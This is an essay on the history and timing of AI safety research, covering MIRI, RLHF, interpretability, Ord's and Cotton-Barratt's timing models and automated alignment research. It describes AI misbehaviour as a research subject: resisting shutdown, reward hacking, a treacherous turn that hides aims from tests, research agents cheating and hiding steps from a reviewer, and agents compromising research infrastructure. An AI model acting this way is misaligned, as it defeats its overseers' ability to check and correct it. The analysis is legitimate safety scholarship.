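MIRI's technical agenda was the most ambitious of the early programmes. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein picked six topics:

- Realistic world-models: how should a system learn about a world that it is itself part of?
- Decision theory: how should it work out what would happen if it did something that it won't in fact do?
- Logical uncertainty: how should it assign probabilities to things that it could calculate in principle but doesn't have time to?
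- Vingean reflection: how can it trust a successor that is smarter than itself, when it can't predict what the successor will do?
- Corrigibility: how can people design a system that doesn't resist correction or being switched off?
- Value learning: how can a system learn what people want from examples?

Research on corrigibility is one example. The profit-maximising system described earlier had a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. If its designers add a reward for shutting down, it may have a reason to press the shutdown button itself. Researchers looked for a set of preferences that would make the system shut down when someone pressed the button, but give it no incentive to influence whether anyone did. Soares and Fallenstein reported a partial solution, but not a satisfactory one.

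Soares and Fallenstein thought theory had to come first, and used chess to explain why. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because nothing in a position determines the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by searching the tree of possible moves. Nobody can search the whole tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand why their practical shortcuts work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of general intelligence before anyone had to judge whether a real system was safe. They accepted that their early work might prove irrelevant, but thought making no preparations was a much larger risk.

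Little of the early research agenda is visible in the systems of 2026. Companies train models on examples of what people prefer, which is a form of value learning, but their methods come from mainstream machine learning. The rest of the agenda mostly concerns idealised reasoners that don't much resemble language models.

MIRI did anticipate that machine learning might lead to AGI. In a strategy conversation that MIRI (2014) published, its director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower algorithms. He and Yudkowsky thought that a safe system would need a very different design from the ground up. They bet that at least one serious project would be willing to build such a system, but so far no leading company has built one.

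In a later strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It thought that little progress had been made relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that most of the field was working on side issues or assuming away the central difficulties. A separate, more engineering-heavy research effort that MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed" by 2020. MIRI now puts policy and public communication ahead of research, and wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

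This is significant because MIRI had argued for early research longer than almost anyone. But MIRI was comparing progress with what it believes is necessary to avoid extinction, which is a very high standard, and research could fall short of it and still be useful. MIRI also changed course partly because the public and policymakers took the risk more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than it had expected. In a note to the update, one staff member disagreed with the choice and thought MIRI could still contribute most through research over the longer term.

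Early thinking had already changed MIRI's own goal. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then looked into the problem and decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to alignment. Reaching that conclusion did not require an advanced AI to experiment on.

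### Five accident problems

The other participants in MIRI's strategy conversation were the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky and two machine-learning researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt wasn't convinced that safety had to be built in from the start. He thought the more technical safety work people did, the later in development they could add safety. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained parts, like neural networks, whose inner workings nobody understood.

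Two years later, both men helped write a very different agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed five practical problems that can lead to accidents. The problems are easiest to explain with a cleaning robot.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The objective leaves out things that people care about | The robot knocks over a vase that is in its way |
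| Reward hacking | The system can score well without doing the job | The robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it covers its camera |
| Scalable supervision | Checking the real objective every time is too expensive | The owner can't inspect every room after every clean |
| Safe exploration | The system does harm while it is learning | The robot tries putting a wet mop into an electrical socket |
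| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | A robot trained in offices uses the same harsh chemicals in a nursery |

Other researchers soon turned several of these problems into experiments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of very simple computer games in which the reward the system sees can differ from what the designers want. Two standard learning algorithms got good at collecting the visible reward but failed the games where it was misleading. This was expected, since neither algorithm had any means of dealing with the difference. Researchers made some progress on side effects. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a method that avoids some of the damage by treating the stated reward as an incomplete description of what people want.

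The problems on the list are still relevant. There are now several benchmarks for reward hacking. Scalable supervision is also a practical problem for companies, because coding agents write more code than any developer can review. Zhao and colleagues point out that people then depend almost entirely on automatic tests to oversee the agents, which is when reward hacking does the most damage.

But much of this work would probably have happened without the 2016 list. Machine-learning researchers were already studying distributional shift by 2009 and safe exploration by 2014. Companies would have discovered reward hacking as soon as customers complained about programs that passed every test but didn't work. The list probably made accidents look like a respectable subject for ordinary machine-learning research some years before the failures became a commercial problem.

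### Learning from human preferences

One method from this period became a standard part of how companies train chatbots. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the 2016 list, led the work in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). The paper addressed the problem that people often can't write down a formula for the behaviour they want, but can recognise it when they see it.

The method repeats three steps. A person looks at two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The system then trains by reinforcement learning to get a high score from the reward model, and produces new clips for people to compare.

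*B-Pref* (2021) gives the formula that connects scores to choices. The reward model scores every moment of a clip, and adding these up gives totals that can be called A and B for the two clips. Then:

Probability that the person prefers the first clip = e^A ÷ (e^A + e^B)

If the two clips' totals are equal, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If the first clip scores 2 and the second scores 1, it gives the first about a 73% chance. If the person picks the second clip, training adjusts the reward model to make that choice more probable. The 5,000 comparisons took only about five hours of human labour, or $36 at the American minimum wage.

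OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and it was an important part of ChatGPT's training. Companies still use versions of it in 2026, often with AI systems supplying some of the judgments. It is the clearest case of companies building their systems with research by people worried about future AI.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably have been invented anyway, though perhaps later. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) cites earlier work on training agents with human feedback, including a formal framework for learning from preferences published in 2012. Companies also had a reason to want chatbots that people liked. Still, getting a result a few years early can matter a lot if people need it in those years, and ChatGPT, which was trained with this method, came out only five years after the paper.

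It is less clear how much training on human feedback has done for safety. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a system can exploit its errors, as it can with any other measure. People can also reward only what they are able to judge, so a system may learn to produce work that looks right when they can't tell whether it is. The method made chatbots behave much better in ordinary use, but it made little progress on the supervision problem in the 2016 list.

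### Looking inside the networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network works inside, instead of only watching what it does. Their most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer whole networks, which might eventually allow people to find and change the parts responsible for dishonesty.

Alexander describes the search for concepts inside AI models in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Researchers had hoped to find single neurons that stood for single concepts, such as "cat", but didn't. In 2023 they found that combinations of neurons seemed to do so, at least in a very small model. By 2024 and 2025 the method was proving unreliable in real language models. Different teams found different sets of combinations in the same AI, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to text unrelated to religion.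 When researchers used these combinations for practical tasks such as detecting lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

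Lindsey's main reason is that current models already need this research. Developers have relied on reading what a model writes while it reasons, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. A model that justifies its cheating in writing is fairly easy to catch, so Thaman's 72% is less reassuring now that models can leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Models have also misbehaved outside tests, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

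*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the new tools, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The tool uses two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe a pattern of internal activity in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Leaving out too much makes the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the descriptions to be informative. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

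Nobody could have built this tool in 2016, because it needs a language model that can write good descriptions. Researchers also couldn't have studied how models behave when they suspect they are being tested until some models could suspect it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, said that Anthropic's work on that behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influenced his team's change of direction. Ord uses the term "nearsightedness" for how badly people judge far in advance what will help, and interpretability research seems to have suffered from it.

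But it may be too early to give up on the original aim. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Some people at OpenAI called this historic, while several interpretability researchers thought it was only fine. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, took a view between these and didn't think it meant interpretability would soon be solved. If Cammarata is right, two of the leading teams turned away from the long-term project shortly before it became much more promising.

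### No control group

We can only guess at the effect of safety researchers' work since 2014, because nobody can rerun those years without them. The effect depends on how useful the work turned out to be and how likely it was that nobody else would have done it in time. Unfortunately, the more useful work seems to have been more likely to get done anyway. Preference learning is the most widely used result and had the most predecessors. MIRI's theory is the least used, and other people were least likely to develop it, since MIRI deliberately chose problems that few others were studying.

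This is roughly what one should expect, since companies adopt work that is close to what they already want. For the same reason, somebody else would probably have done that work. Developing a method that is certain to be useful, but has a 90% chance of appearing in time anyway, is worth about as much on average as developing an equally important theory that has a 10% chance of being useful and that nobody else would develop. So it would be wrong to conclude from ChatGPT that early research should always stay close to current systems, or from MIRI's disappointment that theory was a bad bet.

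Counting hits and misses doesn't help much either. There are only a handful of cases, and the same few people were behind several of them. Christiano worked on MIRI's mathematics before helping write the 2016 list and develop preference learning, so some of MIRI's influence may have come through people instead of theorems. Predictions that came true, such as those about reward hacking, are also easier to remember than predictions of problems that never came up.

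The strongest form of the Turing objection, that anything people did this early would be useless, was wrong. There are at least two counterexamples: people identified reward hacking years before it became a practical problem, and preference learning became part of how companies train their models. We can't yet know whether early research has made a catastrophe less likely, because the systems that might cause one don't exist. Alexander's 50% was too low if "useful" means relevant to the AI that people went on to build. If it means noticeably reducing the risk from smarter-than-human AI, there is little reason to go above 50%, and MIRI's experience is a reason to go below it.

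## Which work should be done early, and which can wait?

Some early research turned out to be useful, but that doesn't mean early was the best time to do it. Whether work on AI accidents would do more good in 2015 or in 2030 depends on the kind of work. Toby Ord set out a way of thinking about this timing in a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. It covered every risk that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, with AI as the main example.

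### Ord's five effects

Nearsightedness is the one effect on Ord's list that favours waiting. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might learn that AI wasn't the greatest danger, that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to predict this, but she would have depended less on luck if she had done the work later.

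The other four effects favour an early start:

- **Course setting** means finding out whether an effort is heading in the right direction, and changing direction if it isn't. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one particular risk when it needs people who can work on anything. The sooner it notices, the less training it wastes.
- **Self-improvement** here means people and organisations becoming more capable, not AI. A degree is worth more at 20 than at 50, because there are more years left to use it. An organisation that becomes more efficient, or less likely to collapse, also benefits for longer if it does so early.
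- **Growth** means using labour now to have more of it later. Money invested at a few percent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people can grow faster than that, because some of them recruit others, and Ord thought one early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours later.
- **Serial depth** is the number of steps that people have to do one after another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, however many builders there are. If alignment needs a long chain of discoveries, hiring more researchers at the end won't make up for a late start.

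Ord was least sure about serial depth. The examples he knew from business had time scales of a couple of years at most, so it might justify starting only a few years before the danger arrives.

He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that early growth or course setting was worth ten times as much. These were rough judgments. He advised people to spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and to leave most research on particular risks for later decades.

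This advice depended on having plenty of time. Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040 and the median among the most prominent AI researchers was 2050. Growth is worth much less over a shorter period. If a field grows by 15% a year, one extra recruit today becomes about 33 researchers after 25 years, but only five after 12 years and two after five years.

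Ord's median estimate now puts transformative AI only about 12 years away. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem than it was, because researchers can experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. So his reasoning now favours putting much more effort into direct work on AI than it did in 2014.

### The exceptions, and a look back

Even in 2014, Ord allowed for some early research on specific risks. People might have to study a risk to find out whether it was credible and which parts of it mattered. Published research might also make the subject respectable enough for academics to join, and would give donors and recruits something concrete to support. Ord valued doing this research early more for its help with course setting or growth than for its results.

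These exceptions cover much of what the early researchers did. MIRI made a major change of course after it thought about alignment and learned that its original plan was dangerous. The 2016 list of accident problems probably did more good by attracting machine-learning researchers than by solving anything. Few of the people working on AI safety at the time would therefore have had to stop under Ord's rule. The rule is more useful as advice about how much early work to do, since a few dozen people doing exploratory research can provide most of these benefits.

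In 2026 an editor at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, drew readers' attention back to the Global Priorities Project analysis. The editor asked whether the community had spent its resources well over the past decade, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and its own size and cohesion. One reader thought the community still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and had several times drained people and money from projects that were growing well. Another wished it had invested in growth as the School for Moral Ambition has, by persuading Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third thought that people who expect advanced AI soon had too much influence on the discussion.

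Three comments are weak evidence, especially when they come from members of the community whose growth is being discussed. But they suggest that the community didn't follow Ord's advice as far as some members wanted.

### The treacherous turn

Ord assumed that people would see the danger better once it was close. In 2015 Alexander gave a reason to doubt this in the case of AI, which is that a system may behave well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called this change in behavior the "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence*.

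Alexander gives the example of an AI whose goal is to cure cancer. While people can easily switch it off, its best plan is to research new medicines, which people will support. Once nobody can stop it, killing everyone becomes a more effective plan, since there would be nobody left to get cancer. The AI has the same goal throughout, but anyone who tested it while it was weak would have seen a diligent medical researcher.

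This can happen without any deception, because a system might never consider a harmful plan until it has the power to carry it out. Alexander compared this to heroin. Animals didn't evolve a defence against it in hundreds of millions of years, because until recently none was clever enough to make it. Developers might catch such a system by simulating a situation in which it has real power. But a more sophisticated system might understand that its developers will retrain it if it misbehaves, and deliberately hide its aims. Simulations wouldn't catch this second system if it could recognise them.

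Alexander's forecast about reward hacking was wrong, which is some evidence that bad behaviour tends to appear early. It is weaker evidence about deliberate concealment, which requires a system that understands its own situation. At least one model has already recognised tests without saying so. Nobody has seen a full treacherous turn, but it is too early to expect one even if the danger is real.

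If Alexander is right, developers can't rely on testing stronger and stronger systems and fixing whatever goes wrong. Somebody has to work out how to verify a system's aims before anyone builds one that could win a conflict with humanity. The argument doesn't show how long before, though. If researchers solve the problem a year before the dangerous system exists, that may be as good as solving it in 2015. So the treacherous turn is a reason not to leave everything to testing at the end, but it isn't a reason to refuse to wait for better tools. (The economist Robin Hanson, who expects AI to develop gradually, favours waiting.)

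### Leaving the research to AI

One of Ord's reasons for nearsightedness was that later researchers might have tools that made the same work easier. In 2026 this has become the best argument for waiting, because those tools may be AI systems that do the research themselves. Suppose that by the end of 2028 AI can do in a week what takes a human researcher a year. Someone who spends 2027 on an alignment problem would then save the field only a week of work. She might have done more good by earning money and paying for AI systems to do the research later.

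OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and hopes it will also work on alignment (*Research acceleration*, September 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that people may need this help. He describes the fundamental challenge of alignment as generalisation, which is whether a model will apply the values it learned in training to new situations. He writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of this and are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI.

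There is already some evidence about how well AI does alignment research. In spring 2026 Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on how a weak supervisor can train a system more capable than itself, a position people may one day be in. In the experiment, a small language model taught a larger one by showing it answers, some of them wrong, and the researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models each teaching method recovered. For example, if the small model gets 60% of questions right and the large one could get 80% with perfect teaching, a method that brings the large model to 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

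Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. The copies of Claude then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. On new kinds of task, their best method recovered 94% for mathematics and 47% for coding. But when Anthropic tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system, it made no statistically significant difference. Anthropic had also deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

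In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Claude worked on ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour and checked its scores on several public benchmarks. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. The researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

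The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. They also beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas for deception closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for Claude. The comparison favors Claude because its agents could improve their methods after seeing the scores, while the people couldn't. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human idea. Still, an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour.

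Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full training. This is encouraging because any plan to hand alignment research over to AI depends on each system helping to make a more capable one safe.

These results are a good reason not to spend years of human effort on reducing failures that benchmarks already measure. They are much weaker evidence about other research. A version of the study with a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

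OpenAI's figures on everyday research show a similar pattern. In October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the agents still struggled with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that needed a lot of correction. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), when OpenAI asked its safety-monitoring researchers about the ideas behind its two latest models, the researchers credited people with every idea they named. But one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for much longer.

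### Who checks the AI's work?

People need to be able to trust AI systems before relying on them to do safety research, and finding out whether to trust them is itself safety research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the usual plan as a chain in which people confirm that one system isn't secretly pursuing its own aims, that system helps show that the next one is safe, and so on up to superintelligence. People can't leave the first check to an AI that they don't yet have reason to trust.

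Research agents already need monitoring. A monitor in the August study found cheating in 2.4% of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. Some agents resubmitted the same method for another chance at a higher score, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI wrote that it could not assume that alignment and safety would keep pace with capabilities.

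Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think the plan could fail even if no AI in the chain is trying to sabotage it. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. For others, experts disagree about what a good answer looks like, and human judgment may be wrong in a consistent direction. One example is judging whether a good score on today's honesty tests means that a far more capable system will be honest. If developers train AIs to do research by winning human approval on tasks like this, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers miss.

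A large amount of research can also look more convincing than it is. Suppose an AI produces ten papers, each with a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. If their mistakes all come from the same false assumption, the chance could be as high as 30%. AI researchers that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions.

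Researchers in other sciences have had time to correct mistakes they shared. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they abandoned the idea after new experiments and better theories. Alignment researchers might not have that time with superintelligence, because a company could release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

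AI can make research mistakes that nobody notices, which is a reason to work early on ways of checking research. It isn't a reason to refuse AI's help, because human researchers make such mistakes too. Chen and colleagues answer that in their study a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decided whether a fix worked. But a person still has to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing. AI agents aren't yet much help with checking either. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that current research agents can't locate reward hacks well enough.

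There may also be little time for the checking if AI speeds up capabilities research first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores ten research areas on how easily AI could speed them up. The five capabilities areas average 6.45 out of 10, and the five safety areas average 5.21. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04, mostly because it depends on new insights and it's hard to tell whether a theorist has made progress. If capabilities research became ten times faster in 2030 and alignment research didn't until 2032, developers would make twenty years of progress in those two years and alignment researchers would make only two years of progress.

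The scores are one person's guesses after about a week of thought, averaged with guesses from AI models, so the exact ranking doesn't deserve much weight. The point about feedback is more convincing, since AI has so far done best at alignment research when it had a clear metric to improve.

### Something for AI to build on

Early human research might also be valuable because AIs that do research will start from it. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people could direct these AIs to work on even a hopelessly incomplete theory. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment about what to study. If Nesov is right, it can make sense to work on a theory that people would need decades to finish, even if advanced AI is only a few years away.

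A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines still make this kind of research about ten times less useful. Half a paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but its author could have spent the time on policy or the safety of current systems. A mistaken theory might also send the AI researchers in the wrong direction. Charbel-Raphaël suspected that theorists might like Nesov's argument because it gives them a reason to continue their existing work.

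In the August study, Chen and colleagues started some runs from a human researcher's idea, and these did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. That seems to count against Nesov, but every run began with a survey of published research and used benchmarks that people had built. The agents also mostly refined methods that people had already invented. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique.

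So a researcher's suggestion about what to try next may soon be worth very little, while a good technique or benchmark could become more valuable because thousands of AI researchers can use it. The study didn't cover theory, so Charbel-Raphaël could still be right about theory. Anthropic similarly concludes that if AI takes over the well-specified problems, people can work on the vaguer and riskier ones that most need human judgment.

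### Bostrom's case for a late pause

If safety research becomes much easier once advanced AI exists, it might be best to develop it quickly and then pause. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) presents a series of models in which this is often the best strategy. The models include only the interests of people alive now, and delay harms this group because many of them will die while they wait.

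The simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would either kill everyone immediately or end ageing, which would raise the average to 1,400 years. In this model, launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it if the risk of extinction is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

Waiting can be better still if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. Suppose the risk that the launch kills everyone starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. Waiting the first year cuts that risk by four percentage points and exposes each person to about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, so it is worthwhile. The risk falls by less in each later year. The version of Bostrom's formula that values all years of life equally gives a best wait of just over three years, when the risk is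 still about 10%. If the risk started at 50%, the best wait would be about seven years, and if it started at 5%, there would be no reason to wait.

A more elaborate model assumes that the speed of safety progress changes:

| Stage | Length | Assumed safety progress | Bostrom's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI is possible | 0 to 20 years, depending on the scenario | Moderate | Researchers can only study weaker systems |
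| Just after it becomes possible | Weeks to months | Very rapid | They can study the real system and use it for research |
| The next stage | About a year | Fast | The easiest improvements are gone, but the system still helps |
| After that | Several years | About the same as before AGI | The remaining problems are harder |
| From then on | Indefinite | Very slow | Only fundamental research or new designs would help |

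With these assumptions, Bostrom concludes that the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years after AGI becomes possible but before deploying it widely. In some scenarios, it's even worth speeding up AI development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

This result depends heavily on the burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than measures. Anthropic's tool for putting a model's internal activity into words gives the assumption some support, because the tool depends on capable models. But the treacherous turn is a reason for doubt. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his mathematical model, a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time. A system that hides its aims might pass every test, which would make researchers more confident without reducing the risk.

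The models don't imply that people should put off safety research until AGI arrives, because they only describe safety progress over time and leave out the effort it takes. A pause of a few months would probably do much more good if researchers had already prepared tests and monitoring and the company had already decided which results would stop the launch.

Someone also has to be able to pause. Bostrom thinks the leading developer could use some of its lead for extra precautions, but he notes that any lead is currently a few months at most. He lists many ways a wider pause could go wrong, such as driving development into secret programmes or lasting forever, and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. The models also leave out future generations, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that counting them can justify very long delays if the delays reduce extinction risk.

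### Sorting the work

The table assumes that AI able to do most research is two to fifteen years away. If it were much further off, delay would harm recruitment and training more and work on current systems less.

| Kind of work | Effect of delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether the field is working on the right problems | Loses a lot | Other people's effort goes to waste in the meantime |
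| Monitoring and containing AI systems that do research | Loses a lot | Companies already use these systems |
| Building benchmarks and ways to check AI's research | Loses a lot | People need them before they can rely on the results |
| Training researchers and building organisations | Loses, but less as AI gets closer | The benefits take years to grow |
| Theory that needs many steps in sequence | Probably loses | Extra people can't make up the lost time, though AI might |
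| Publishing techniques, partial theories and failed experiments | Loses a little | It is cheap, and AI researchers can build on them |
| Reducing failures that benchmarks already measure | Gains, unless the failures are harming people now | AI can soon do much of this more cheaply |
| Designing safeguards for one particular future system | Gains | Nobody knows yet how the system will work |
| Final testing before a launch | Has to wait | The system has to exist first |

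## What if smarter-than-human AI is decades away?

If smarter-than-human AI doesn't arrive until 2050 or later, research from 2026 has to stay relevant for a long time before anyone needs it, and many other people will probably have worked on the same problems by then. Both lower the value of doing the research now. But nobody knows when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, so researchers have to decide how to divide their effort between preparing for an early arrival and preparing for a late one.

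Which project to choose depends on how likely each arrival date is and how much good a given effort would do if AI arrived then. If effort would do ten times as much good in early scenarios as in late ones, a project aimed at early scenarios can be the better choice even if they are only a fifth as likely.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared safety work aimed at roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at its arrival in 20 to 70 years. He left out later dates because work done now probably matters less for them. At the time, almost everyone thought a late arrival was much more likely than an early one, and he wanted to know whether that was a good enough reason to concentrate on preparing for a late arrival.

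His answer depends on how the chance of success grows with effort. Nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, even to within a factor of ten. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt imagines that such a problem has a hidden threshold. Researchers solve it completely once they have put in enough work, and not at all before that. If they have no idea of the scale of the threshold, it is about as likely to lie between 100 and 200 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 20,000. Every doubling of the total work then adds the same amount to the chance of success, which means that the chance rises with the logarithm of effort:

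Chance of success = ln(total work ÷ least work that could be enough) ÷ ln(most work it could take ÷ least work that could be enough)

Suppose the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years. That range contains about ten doublings, so each doubling of the work adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. An extra researcher-year raises that chance by about one in 6,900 if researchers will do 1,000 years of work before AI arrives, but by only about one in 69,000 if they will do 10,000.

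If smarter-than-human AI arrives early, there will have been less time for research on accidents and less of it done, so each extra year of research matters more. This is the main reason to give an early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify.

The rule can fail when people know something about how hard it is to make AI safe. Suppose it takes at least 5,000 researcher-years of routine engineering, and researchers can complete only 1,000 if smarter-than-human AI arrives early. An extra researcher-year would achieve nothing in that scenario, so researchers should aim at later ones, where they still have a chance. A long chain of discoveries that nobody can speed up would have the same effect.

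### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt's first model assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much work other people do later:

Value of early-scenario work ÷ value of late-scenario work = (chance of early AI ÷ chance of late AI) × (relevance of today's work to the early problem ÷ its relevance to the late one) × (total work on the late problem ÷ total work on the early one)

The relevance term accounts for nearsightedness, meaning that people can see more clearly what will help if AI is close. The total work includes everything anyone will do before the AI arrives.

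In the second model, work on each problem attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially. Adding 1% to the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that extra 1% raises the chance of success by the same amount whether AI arrives in 15 years or 50. The value of extra work on a scenario therefore depends only on how likely the scenario is and how much work has already gone into it. If 100 researcher-years have gone into the early problem and 300 into the late one, one more researcher-year adds 1% to the early total but only a third of a percent to the late total.

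To fill in the numbers, Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute.

| Ratio | Colleagues' estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AI ÷ chance of late AI | Eight estimates, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early ÷ late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, late ÷ early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, late ÷ early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

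With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra year of work aimed at early AI does about three times as much good as one aimed at late AI. The second model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at late AI does about one and a half times as much good.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. Attention to a problem attracts more attention, but it can't grow exponentially forever, and assuming that it does overstates the value of late-scenario work. He concluded that early-scenario and late-scenario work have broadly similar value, that late-scenario work is useful mainly because it attracts more people, and that the field should perhaps do more early-scenario work.

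His colleagues' estimates vary so much that they can produce almost any answer. Multiplying the lowest estimates together gives 0.12 in the first model, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The second model ranges from 0.17 to 17. These extremes may combine different people's guesses, so it is fairer to change one estimate at a time and keep the others at their medians. In the first model, only one of the estimates in the table then reverses the result. If the late problem will receive just 1.4 times as much work as the early one, the answer falls to 0.46. The second model is less stable. It favours early work if the two scenarios are about equally likely, or if the late problem has already received 6.5 times as much work.

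With the median values for everything except the probabilities, aiming at late AI makes sense in the first model only if late AI is more than 15 times as likely as early AI, compared with three times as likely in the second. So people who expect a late arrival have a much better case for recruiting and training researchers than for doing research that only applies to late AI.

### The same models in 2026

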